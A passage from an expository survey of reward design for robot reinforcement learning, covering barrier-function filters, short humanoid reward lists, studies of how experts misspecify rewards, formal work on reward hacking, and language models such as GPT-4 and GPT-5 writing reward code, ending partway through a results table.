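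Limits can also act directly on the robot's commands. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) used a control barrier function, a hand-written function *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the safety limit. For an obstacle, *h* is the gap between it and the robot. A filter allows the gap to close no faster than α*h*, where the designer chooses α. With α = 1 per second and a gap of half a metre, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If the policy outputs a command of 0.8, the filter reduces it to 0.5 and the reward function penalizes the policy for the original command.

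The filter runs only during training, in the hope that the policy will learn to work without it. Yang and colleagues tested this on a simple simulated agent that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
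| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

An agent trained with only the filter came to rely on it and, once the filter was removed, did worse than an agent trained with neither the filter nor the extra reward term. Most of the improvement came from the extra reward term. Adding the filter as well raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, which could be chance, though the gap grew to about four points in a test with noisy movement.

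With both parts, a real G1 climbed stairs 30 cm high that a policy trained without those parts could not climb. The stair-climbing reward also had a revised term for lifting the feet and a new penalty on foot forces, so the barrier may not account for all of the improvement. The method lengthens the list of reward terms, since it keeps the ordinary ones and adds another, and people have to write *h* for each new hazard.

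### Humanoids with fewer terms

Humanoids fall more easily than four-legged robots, and their designers have tended to write longer lists of reward terms. The weighted sum in *Humanoid-Gym* (2024), for instance, includes a reward for putting each foot down and lifting it on a set schedule. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) say there are usually more than 20 terms. Converting guidance terms into changes in potential, as Jeon and colleagues did, makes training less sensitive to their weights but doesn't reduce the number of weights.

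Seo and colleagues, at Amazon, included only the terms they could not do without, which came to fewer than ten. The robot earned reward for following the commanded velocity and turning rate, for swinging its feet at the right height and for staying up. It lost reward for straying far from a default pose, for turning or crossing its feet, for leaning and for jerky commands. As with ANYmal, the penalties grew during training, but here the program raised them as the robot stayed up for longer. Nearly the same list worked for both the G1 and the T1, and with three learning algorithms. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card, even with rough ground and random pushes.

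Their experiments compare algorithms rather than reward lists, so they show that this short list is enough, but not that the longer ones had unnecessary terms. The list is also about as long as Rudin and colleagues' list for a four-legged robot. Other parts of the program do some of what other designers use reward terms for. The program mirrors the robot's experience from left to right to encourage a symmetrical walk, ends an episode if anything but a foot touches the ground, and sets the commanded velocity to zero a fifth of the time so that the robot learns to stand when it should.

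A shorter list also makes it easier to find out why a training run went wrong, because fewer weights could be the cause. With 15-minute runs, a designer can try dozens of versions in a day, but somebody still has to watch the robot and decide whether the result is what they wanted.

All these rewards depend on quantities that a simulator provides directly. A physical robot cannot directly measure how fast its body is moving, so a reward for matching a commanded velocity needs a motion-capture system or a carefully calibrated estimate. *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) presents a reward for humanoids that needs only the robot's internal inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. In simulation, the G1 and the T1 learned to walk from 14 minutes of experience. This is not directly comparable to Seo and colleagues' 15 minutes, during which thousands of simulated robots practised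 at once.

Bohlinger and Peters also used stiffer joint control and mirrored experience. Learning took over an hour without these two choices, which also reduced falls during training by 81%. Fourteen minutes is short enough to make training on a physical humanoid realistic. Training on the robot would also remove the need to build a simulator, but the reward could then use only what the robot's own sensors can measure.

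## From 2021: experiments on how experts get rewards wrong

Robots have learned to walk well with hand-tuned rewards, but these successes don't show how often designers get a reward wrong. Most earlier reports of failure, such as the circling bicycle and the flipped brick, were anecdotes. From 2021, researchers audited published rewards, watched experts write new ones, and trained weaker and stronger learners on the same flawed reward. They mostly used driving simulators, games and small grids, where training takes little compute and the real aim is often easier to measure than it is for a robot.

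### Rewards that favour crashing over staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, ten of them in depth. They devised eight checks for reward functions, most of which a designer can apply without training a policy.

| Check | What they found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward contain guidance that could change the best policy? | 13 of the 19 papers clearly used guidance terms; none of the 8 they studied in depth separated these from the true objective |
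| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate a sensible amount of risk? | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Do trained policies exploit a loophole? | No disasters, but one car kept to the centre of the track when a better line existed |
| Is something missing that people care about? | A typical omission would be passenger comfort |
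| Does it count anything twice? | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs would overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Does the paper describe the whole problem? | Only 1 of 10 fully gave the reward, discount factor, ending rules and time step |

Knox and colleagues treat failure on any of the first four tests as a fault in the reward and failure on the others as a warning. One guidance term penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

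For the second check, they compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well for half its journey and then crashes. Suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre and loses 3 for a collision. On a 10 km journey, crashing halfway returns 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked returns 0. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate had this fault of scoring the crash above staying parked.

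The third check finds how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If the collision penalty is 20, a completed journey returns 10 and a crash halfway returns −15. A car that completes its journey with probability *p* breaks even with a parked one when

10*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 0,

which gives *p* = 0.6. That is three completed journeys for every two crashes, or one crash every 20 km. With a reward of 1 per kilometre, the penalty always equals the break-even distance, so a designer who will accept only one crash per million kilometres needs a penalty of a million. Even the most cautious of the nine published rewards would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but errors of that size hardly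 matter here.

A huge crash penalty might teach an unskilled car never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, much as Hwangbo and colleagues did with ANYmal's penalties. The small penalty is a temporary training aid, and the final objective still reflects how bad a crash is.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

The survey by Booth and colleagues suggests that trial and error is just as common outside driving research. Half of the 24 practitioners surveyed had most recently written a reward for a robot. They could give several answers about where their first version came from. Fifteen mentioned intuition about how the agent would learn, 15 had started from someone else's reward, and only 10 had specified a performance objective. Seven had seen the agent exploit a loophole, and 13 had changed the reward because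 learning had stalled at a poor level.

Booth and colleagues studied the process directly with a simulated task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it cannot eat while thirsty. Drinking removes thirst, which returns with probability 0.1 per step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and success is measured by the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The simplest correct reward is 1 when the agent is fed and 0 otherwise.

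Booth and colleagues first tested 5,196 such rewards by computer. They ranked the rewards by how much the agent ate during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| What changed | Rewards ranked | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
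| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 in every other state. The agent was fed for about 94,000 of its 400,000 training steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 13,000 with 0.99. A designer who settled on this reward while using 0.8 might wrongly conclude that 0.99 is a bad discount factor. Similarly, a comparison of two algorithms may favour the one the designer used while tuning the reward.

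Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best, as it did for the arm reaching for a cup. The learning rate affects only training, so its low correlation is clearer evidence.

Some rewards worked across several settings. The best one at a discount factor of 0.99 gave 0.5 when the agent was fed and −0.05 when it was hungry, regardless of thirst. This is the simplest correct reward, rescaled and shifted. When Booth and colleagues retested it at discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5, it did at least as well as the rewards that had ranked first there. It did worse than the top-ranked reward at the higher learning rate.

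They then gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Participants could train as many agents as time allowed, watch them and inspect graphs of their progress. They knew how success would be measured, and the designers of the ten best agents would receive a bonus of $10.

A reward counted as valid if an agent following its optimal policy ate as much as one following the optimal policy for the simplest correct reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) therefore failed to specify the task correctly in at least one layout.

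All the available algorithms could learn from the simplest reward, but 97% of participants added guidance. Most (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each state was. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues identify overlooking this as the main cause of invalid rewards.

### Why participant P25's agent should never eat

Participant P25 reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This led to the following reward:

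| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step indefinitely, even though each number looks sensible on its own. The table shows a lucky trip, on which the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty. It ignores discounting and assumes the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids.

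| Stage | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 on average | 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × −1 = −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Whole trip** | **29** | **2.65** |
| **Drinking for 29 steps instead** | **29** | **8.7** |

The agent avoids becoming thirsty on only 39% of trips, since 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. On the others, it has to turn back without eating. The best policy is therefore to drink forever and never eat, although the reward is highest for being fed. Even changing 0.3 to −0.3 would only make trying to eat about as good as drinking forever, because the agent loses so much reward walking back thirsty.

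If the food is only three steps away, eating averages about 0.32 per step, including failed trips, which is slightly more than drinking. The same four reward values can therefore specify the right task in one layout and the wrong one in another. Participant P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", but submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. The function was valid for adjacent corners but not for opposite ones.

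### How far the study generalises

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) overfitted their reward to an algorithm, meaning that they had tried and rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is loose because someone who correctly picked the best reward for one algorithm could be counted as overfitting if a rejected reward worked better with another. When Booth and colleagues averaged performance over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had rejected a clearly better reward.

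The 53% figure also depends on the difficulty of the task. The first 12 participants used a 6-by-6 grid, and eight of them wrote invalid rewards. After seeing them struggle, Booth and colleagues switched to a 4-by-4 grid, and eight of the next 18 participants wrote invalid rewards. All but one of the participants were students, including seven undergraduates, and anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth counted as an expert. Engineers who spend months on one robot would probably notice an agent that only drinks.

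On the other hand, these participants had to choose only four numbers and had been told exactly what success meant. A walking robot's reward may have 20 terms, and there may be no agreed measure of a good walk. The study is good evidence that people who understand the algorithms still judge rewards one state at a time, but it can't be used to estimate what share of robot rewards are wrong. The drop from 25 valid rewards to 14 also shows that a reward can pass in an easy layout and fail in a harder one.

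### One reward for training and another for the task

Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced Hungry Thirsty in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) to show that the best reward for an agent with limited training need not be the measure of success itself. They kept that measure fixed and searched for the reward that produced the most successful agents.

The best reward function they found gave 1 for being fed and thirsty, 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty. The small difference between the last two values rewards a hungry agent for drinking, although only eating counts as success. An agent that could calculate its best policy perfectly would gain nothing from this difference. It helps because the learner is limited, so a different learner may need different values, which is consistent with the low correlations that Booth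 and colleagues found.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and one tuned to help a particular algorithm learn it. Knox and colleagues likewise advise designers to keep guidance separate from the task reward and to report the total for each. When a single list of terms is used for both purposes, as is usual for walking robots, the total reward may rise because the robot performs the task better or because it follows the guidance more closely.

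### Stronger learners can do worse

A training reward that differs from the task may cause harm only when the learner is strong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by training policies on nine deliberately flawed rewards and scoring those policies on a true reward. The four simulated settings were road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game.

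In one traffic task, the policy controls a car joining a motorway. The true reward favours short average journey times, and the flawed one favours a similar-sounding goal, high average speed. Policies with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. Suppose all ten cars travel at 25 metres per second if the car merges. If it stops instead and the other nine travel at 30, the average speed rises to 27, but the passenger in the stopped car never arrives.

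Pan and colleagues varied network size by factors of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine rewards, greater capability led to a lower true reward. In four of those cases, the drop was sudden and came with a new kind of behaviour, so it was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. Other changes that engineers normally regard as improvements had similar effects. In the Atari game, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration reduced the true reward but left the flawed one about the same. In the epidemic task, more testing for infections slightly reduced the true reward.

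The other four flawed rewards did not cause this harm. In one version of the Atari game, larger networks flew better and scored higher on both measures. Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so five out of nine does not estimate how often ordinary designers' rewards fail this way. The experiments do show that a reward can pass every test with one network and fail with a larger one. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer with the final reward than they did while tuning it, which would create the same risk.

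### When a flawed reward is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a flawed reward could be safe however hard a learner optimised it. Let *J*₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and *J*₂(π) its expected return under the flawed one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

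*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

A flawed reward function and the true one form an unhackable pair if switching from one policy to another can never raise the flawed return while lowering the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the written reward gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen, the written and true rewards are an unhackable pair, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. This is because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the written reward but lower on the true one. If the written reward includes only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much.

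The first pair is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, while another cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen.

| Policy | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attic always | 1 | 1 |
| Attic 90% of the time, kitchen always | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The written reward now favours the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two rewards weight these frequencies differently, some small change in the frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other, and random policies allow arbitrarily small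 changes. The result still holds when only policies that already do well on the flawed reward are considered. For any finite set of policies, however, some unhackable and non-trivial pairs of rewards always exist.

The theorem rules out a complete guarantee for almost any simplified reward, but it gives little indication of how much damage to expect. A pair is hackable even if the possible loss is tiny, and even if no learning algorithm would make the harmful switch. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a less strict one, under which reward hacking occurs only when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. By that standard, a cleaning robot that neglects the kitchen isn't hacking its reward if the base policy is the owner's previous robot,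 which cleaned less. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this kind of definition for a method that uses feedback to correct a written reward. It proves that, under its assumptions, optimising the corrected reward does no worse than the base policy.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers test a reward in only a few situations, a robot should perhaps trust it only in similar ones. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats this as an inference problem. It assumes the designer chose a reward formula that produces good behaviour in the training environment, and infers which true rewards would make that choice likely.

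Let *v* be the weights that the designer wrote and *w* the unknown true weights. Bayes' rule gives

P(*w* | *v*) ∝ P(*v* | *w*) P(*w*), with P(*v* | *w*) ∝ exp(β *w* · μ(*v*)).

Here μ(*v*) contains the feature totals (as in Abbeel and Ng's method) of the policy trained with *v*. The number β sets how reliably the designer picks a good formula. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses Singh, Lewis and Barto's terms to describe the same assumption, that the designer has approximately solved the problem of finding a reward that leads to good behaviour.

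Suppose a robot crosses a map of dirt and grass. The designer writes a cost of 1 for each square of dirt and 2 for each square of grass. On the training map, the robot can reach its goal over six squares of dirt or four of grass, so the written reward sends it over the dirt, for a total of −6 rather than −8. If grass really costs 2, then with β = 1 and one candidate formula for each route, the designer would choose the formula that leads to the dirt with probability

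e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.88.

If the true penalty for grass is only 1, the grass route totals −4, and the probability falls to 0.12. The written formula is therefore about seven times as likely if the true penalty is 2.

The training map has no lava, and the designer didn't mention any. True penalties of 0 and 10 per square of lava would lead to the same behaviour in training, so the written reward is no evidence for one over the other. Suppose a new map offers a shortcut across two squares of lava. The shortcut's total penalty is either 0 or 20, while a dirt route has a penalty of 6 in both cases. A planner that guards against the worst plausible reward takes the dirt route, but one that optimises the written formula crosses the lava.

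Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran simulated experiments of this kind, in which lava appeared only after training. Their cautious planner entered the lava much less often than a planner that treated the written reward as correct. The method still needs observations that distinguish lava from familiar ground. It can also be too cautious, because a harmless doormat that the designer never mentioned is just as unfamiliar as lava.

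Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because many participants wrote rewards that were valid in some layouts but not in others. The support is only partial, since five of the 30 rewards were invalid even in the easy layouts. The optimal behaviour under those five rewards in the easy layouts would mislead a program built on the assumption that the designer had chosen well.

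### Checking a reward against people's rankings

Another reply is to find the mistake before training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended Knox and colleagues' comparison of outcomes into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several examples of behaviour, and a program checks whether the reward ranks each pair the same way. The score is

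(*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*)),

where *P* is the number of pairs on which they agree, *Q* the number on which they disagree, *X* the number tied only under the reward, and *Y* the number tied only in the person's ranking. It ranges from −1 to 1.

In a driving example, a safe journey returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A car that crashes on 10% of its journeys has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so driving it has a higher expected return than leaving it parked, but most people would rather leave it parked. The reward's ranking matches people's preferences on the other five of the six possible pairs, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Adding a change in potential to the reward would not alter the score over unlimited time, as long as the examples start from the same states.

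A reward function that treats a 10% crash rate as acceptable can still score 0.67, which seems fairly good. The formula counts every pair equally, however serious the mistake, and it can reveal a fault only if the examples include the relevant behaviour. Designers should therefore look at the pairs on which the two rankings disagree as well as the total score. In a test with 11 practitioners, most preferred a version that also plotted the rankings side by side.

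These practitioners compared pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty and picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they had only the formulas, and 93% of the time when they also had the score. The comparison favored the score because the ranking of 12 examples came from the task's own measure of success. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and take time to produce.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test that used human judgements. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips. All eleven practitioners could check how their weights scored both clips in a pair, but only six received the overall score. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards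 touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five participants' rewards.

The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small and results varied widely within them. For the group without the score, the published average and standard error would fit one participant whose reward nearly always worked and four whose rewards hardly ever did. Participants with the score still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. These changes were quick because the feedback did not require training a policy each time.

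To remove this labour, Muslimani and colleagues trained a reward model to maximise a smooth version of the score. Their method differs from Christiano and colleagues' mainly in how it treats mistaken answers. If a person's answer contradicts the model's returns by a margin of 10, the usual loss is about 10 and keeps growing with the margin. The new loss never exceeds 2, so a few mistaken answers have less influence. It matched or beat the usual loss on Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, and produced more distinct driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

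*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) also covers the choice of terms. The designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters, so that "avoid tolls" becomes "minimize cost". The designer then finds measurable quantities for these objectives and uses a diagram of cause and effect to remove redundant ones. Finally, a program sets the weights by asking a person to compare imaginary outcomes.

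For example, a person might be asked whether saving ten minutes is worth an extra $5. If a minute is worth between $0 and $1, each answer to a well-chosen question halves the range, and ten answers narrow it to about a tenth of a cent. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. This is far easier than guessing weights and retraining a robot, if people answer hypothetical questions consistently.

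Shi and Knox present the theory without an experiment, and one of their examples shows that choosing what to measure is still difficult. They suggest measuring collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A car that brakes hard to avoid a child also has a high peak acceleration, so even carefully chosen weights would penalize the correct action.

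## From 2023: language models that write reward code

In 2023, researchers began using large language models to do the usual trial and error of reward design. The model writes the reward as ordinary code, which engineers can read and which takes little compute to run in thousands of simulated robots. On many simulated tasks, this code trains better policies than the rewards that came with the benchmark, judged by criteria that people still define.

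### Filling in a template

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 chose the numbers in a reward whose terms people had already written. Each term measured the gap between a quantity, such as the height of the robot's body, and its target. GPT-4 first expanded the user's instruction into a description of the movement by filling in a template, then wrote code that set the targets and weights. A planner, rather than a trained policy, controlled the robot. It repeatedly simulated possible movements and sent the robot the first action of the best one, so a user could watch the result at once and ask for a change.

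The system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand. A baseline in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills handled 50%. Without the template, when the task was to open a drawer, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for bringing the hand to the handle. But people had to write a template for each type of robot, and GPT-4 could use only the terms on their list. For a real arm, Yu and colleagues also wrote a term for steady movement, because the planner found manoeuvres that the hardware could not perform.

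### How Eureka searches for a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, did without templates. Their program works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that computes the robot's observations.
2. It writes 16 reward functions, each of which also reports the values of its separate terms.
3. The program trains a policy on each reward function that runs, and scores the policy with a task metric.
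4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, its score, and the value of each term at intervals during training.
5. It writes 16 revised versions, and the loop continues for five rounds.

With five separate searches per task, the program could try up to 400 reward functions.

Ma and colleagues describe this as a reward design problem, a formulation they take from Singh, Lewis and Barto. Let *A*(*R*) be the policy that a learning algorithm produces from the reward *R*, and let *F* be a function that scores policies. The problem is to find the *R* that maximises

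*F*(*A*(*R*)).

The search changes only *R*. The simulator, the learning algorithm and *F* stay fixed, and people supply all three.

In one example, the statistics helped GPT-4 revise a reward for a running humanoid. The reward was *e*ᵛ + *e*ʰ, where *v* is the forward speed and *h* the height of the torso. During training the speed term rose from about 1 to over 200, while the height term stayed near 3.3. From these numbers GPT-4 concluded that the height term was having little effect. It divided the speed by 5 and the height by 10 before taking the exponentials, which reduces the speed term from 200 to about 2.9 at a speed of 5.3. It also added a penalty on energy. With the new reward, the score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

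When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the scores, without the per-term statistics, the average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%. Revision also helped, as two rounds of 16 reward functions worked better than writing 32 at the start and keeping the best. GPT-3.5, an older model, did worse than GPT-4 but still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most of the nine tasks.

### Better than the experts' rewards?

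The tests covered 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot, and 20 of the tasks were for a pair of five-fingered hands. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed the benchmarks' human-written rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the headline figure seems to include ties. The average is conservative in one respect, because the team capped each task's score at three times the human level to limit the influence of a few outliers.

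The comparison somewhat favours Eureka. Engineers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the human rewards, which helped those rewards, but Eureka had the larger advantage of choosing among hundreds of candidates by the same metric used in the final comparison. On two of the hand tasks, Ma and colleagues also added the human reward's success bonus to Eureka's reward.

Some of the human rewards were also poor. On a task that involved pouring from a kettle into a bucket, the benchmark's reward produced a success rate of 11%, which rose to 91% after GPT-4 revised the reward once. GPT-4 kept the distances used in the original. Its main change was to make bringing the spout to the bucket count roughly 17 to 25 times as much, relative to keeping the fingers near the handles. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.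 That fits what Booth and colleagues saw in people who had only four numbers to choose.

GPT-4 makes mistakes of its own. For a hand that turns an object, it added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object faster than 5 radians per second. The code was

penalty = exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) for speeds above 5.

This is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 but only 0.00005 at 6, so the penalty almost vanishes for the fast spins it was meant to discourage. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, perhaps by chance, since the search trained only one policy per candidate. Eureka selects reward functions by their scores and doesn't check whether each term works as described.

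### What the task metric leaves out

People wrote a metric for each of the 29 tasks. For opening a cabinet, it is whether the door has moved more than 0.39, and for the running humanoid, it is the distance covered per step. A metric is much easier to write than a dense reward because it doesn't have to guide a policy that can't yet do the task. But it has to be right, since the search optimises it. The benchmark describes one task, DoorCloseInward, as opening a closed door, but the task's metric is the opposite of the one for DoorOpenInward, so it presumably counts a closed door as success. When the description and the metric conflict, the search keeps the reward functions that score best on the metric.

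A correct but incomplete metric can miss faults in how a humanoid moves. In a separate experiment, a person watched the robot after each round and described its faults in everyday language, which replaced the automatic statistics. The first reward produced something like a forward squat jump, the second a "duck walk" with a very low torso, and the third hopping on one foot. In the next revision, GPT-4 dropped the low-torso penalty it had added earlier, and the person had to ask for it back.

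The resulting robot ran at 5.58, compared with 7.53 for the best robot from the automatic search, but 15 of 20 people preferred the slower one. The written task was to run as fast as possible, so the metric measured speed and had no term for whether people would accept the way the robot ran.

### Moving to a real robot

A metric computed in a simulator can also reward behaviour that a real robot can't reproduce. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, point out that a simulated robot can often raise its score by overworking its motors. Eureka's search will then tend to discard reward functions that penalize high torque. If a penalty is added by hand afterwards, someone again has to choose its weight. Ma and colleagues instead added an instruction to the prompt to include reward terms that keep the movement stable and smooth.

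They also used GPT-4 to choose how to randomise the simulator. The program first changed one physical parameter at a time, such as friction, to find the range in which the trained policy still worked. GPT-4 then chose which parameters to randomise and a range for each within those limits. The team trained 16 policies with different choices and tested them all on a real Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, which had to walk at 2 metres per second along a five-metre track.

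| Reward | Randomisation | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 |
| GPT-4, no safety instruction | None | 0 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | None | 1.21 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | Human | 1.35 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 |

With the safety instruction, a robot that otherwise could not walk reached 1.21 metres per second. GPT-4's reward did about as well as the human one when both used the human randomisation (1.35 against 1.32 metres per second), so most of the remaining improvement came from the randomisation rather than the reward. The ranges measured in the simulator were essential to the randomisation. When GPT-4 had to choose the randomisation without them, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many tripped the motors' power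 protection.

The same method trained a Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward function. In the laboratory, where a strap supported it, the robot stayed on for an average of 15 seconds, and outdoors it once balanced for more than four minutes. This is good evidence that the method works on new tasks. But Ma and colleagues could not identify the best policy in the table from simulation, so people had to test all 16 on the robot.

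### Reviewing the behaviour on video

Eureka's statistics can't distinguish two policies that earn similar numbers by different means. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, added a review of videos by GPT-5, which accepts images as well as text. They also extended the formal problem to include an instruction *I*. If *E* is the environment, *L* the learning algorithm and *S* a function that scores how well a policy follows the instruction, the aim is to find

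*R*\* = argmax *S*(*L*(*E*, *R*), *I*).

Eureka's *F* scores a policy against a fixed metric. Here *S* compares the behaviour with the instruction, so two policies that both complete the task can receive different scores.

The Reward Design Agent first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions with terms for these subtasks. After training a policy on each function, it examines three recorded attempts per policy and scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, giving a reason for each score. It keeps the reward function with the best average, may reword one subtask, and revises the code. The search lasts five rounds.

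In one task, a robot arm has to plug in a charger. The first policy carried the charger to the socket and stopped in front of it. GPT-5's review found that the reward levelled off near the socket, so pushing further would have added little reward. The revised code added a term that rises sharply over the last centimetre.

A second task requires a humanoid to push a package to a target with both hands. Eureka's policies threw or kicked it there, which the benchmark accepts because it only checks whether the package is within 10 cm of the target. An early policy from the Reward Design Agent pushed the package with its torso. GPT-5 detected this and changed the code to multiply the rewards for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. With contact scores of 0.9 and 0, the robot gets none of these rewards, whereas averaging the scores would still give it 45%.

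GPT-5 missed a flaw in a first-round reward for this task, which gave 8 for success and up to 1.1 per step for posture, contact and progress. Because success ends the episode and the discount factor is 0.98, a robot that can collect more than 8 × (1 − 0.98) = 0.16 per step earns more by stopping just short of the target than by reaching it. The review of a first-round policy describes a package that came to rest very close to the target and stayed there until time ran out. GPT-5 attributed this to imprecise placement and revised the hand contact. A hand-written reward in 2017 had the same kind of mistake, which led the brick-stacking arm to keep holding its brick.

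### Results on sixteen tasks

Lee and colleagues compared the two programs, both written by GPT-5, on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four tasks for a humanoid. They measured success with the benchmarks' hand-written checks. To measure how well a policy followed its instruction, they had GPT-4.1 rate videos on a five-point scale, then converted the ratings to a range from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Tabletop: instruction | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: instruction | Humanoid: success |
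|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Human, sparse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0 |

Both programs beat the human-written rewards by a wide margin, but they performed more similarly to each other. They had the same success rate on seven tasks, and each did better on some of the other nine.

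| Task | Reward Design Agent | Eureka |
|---|---|---|
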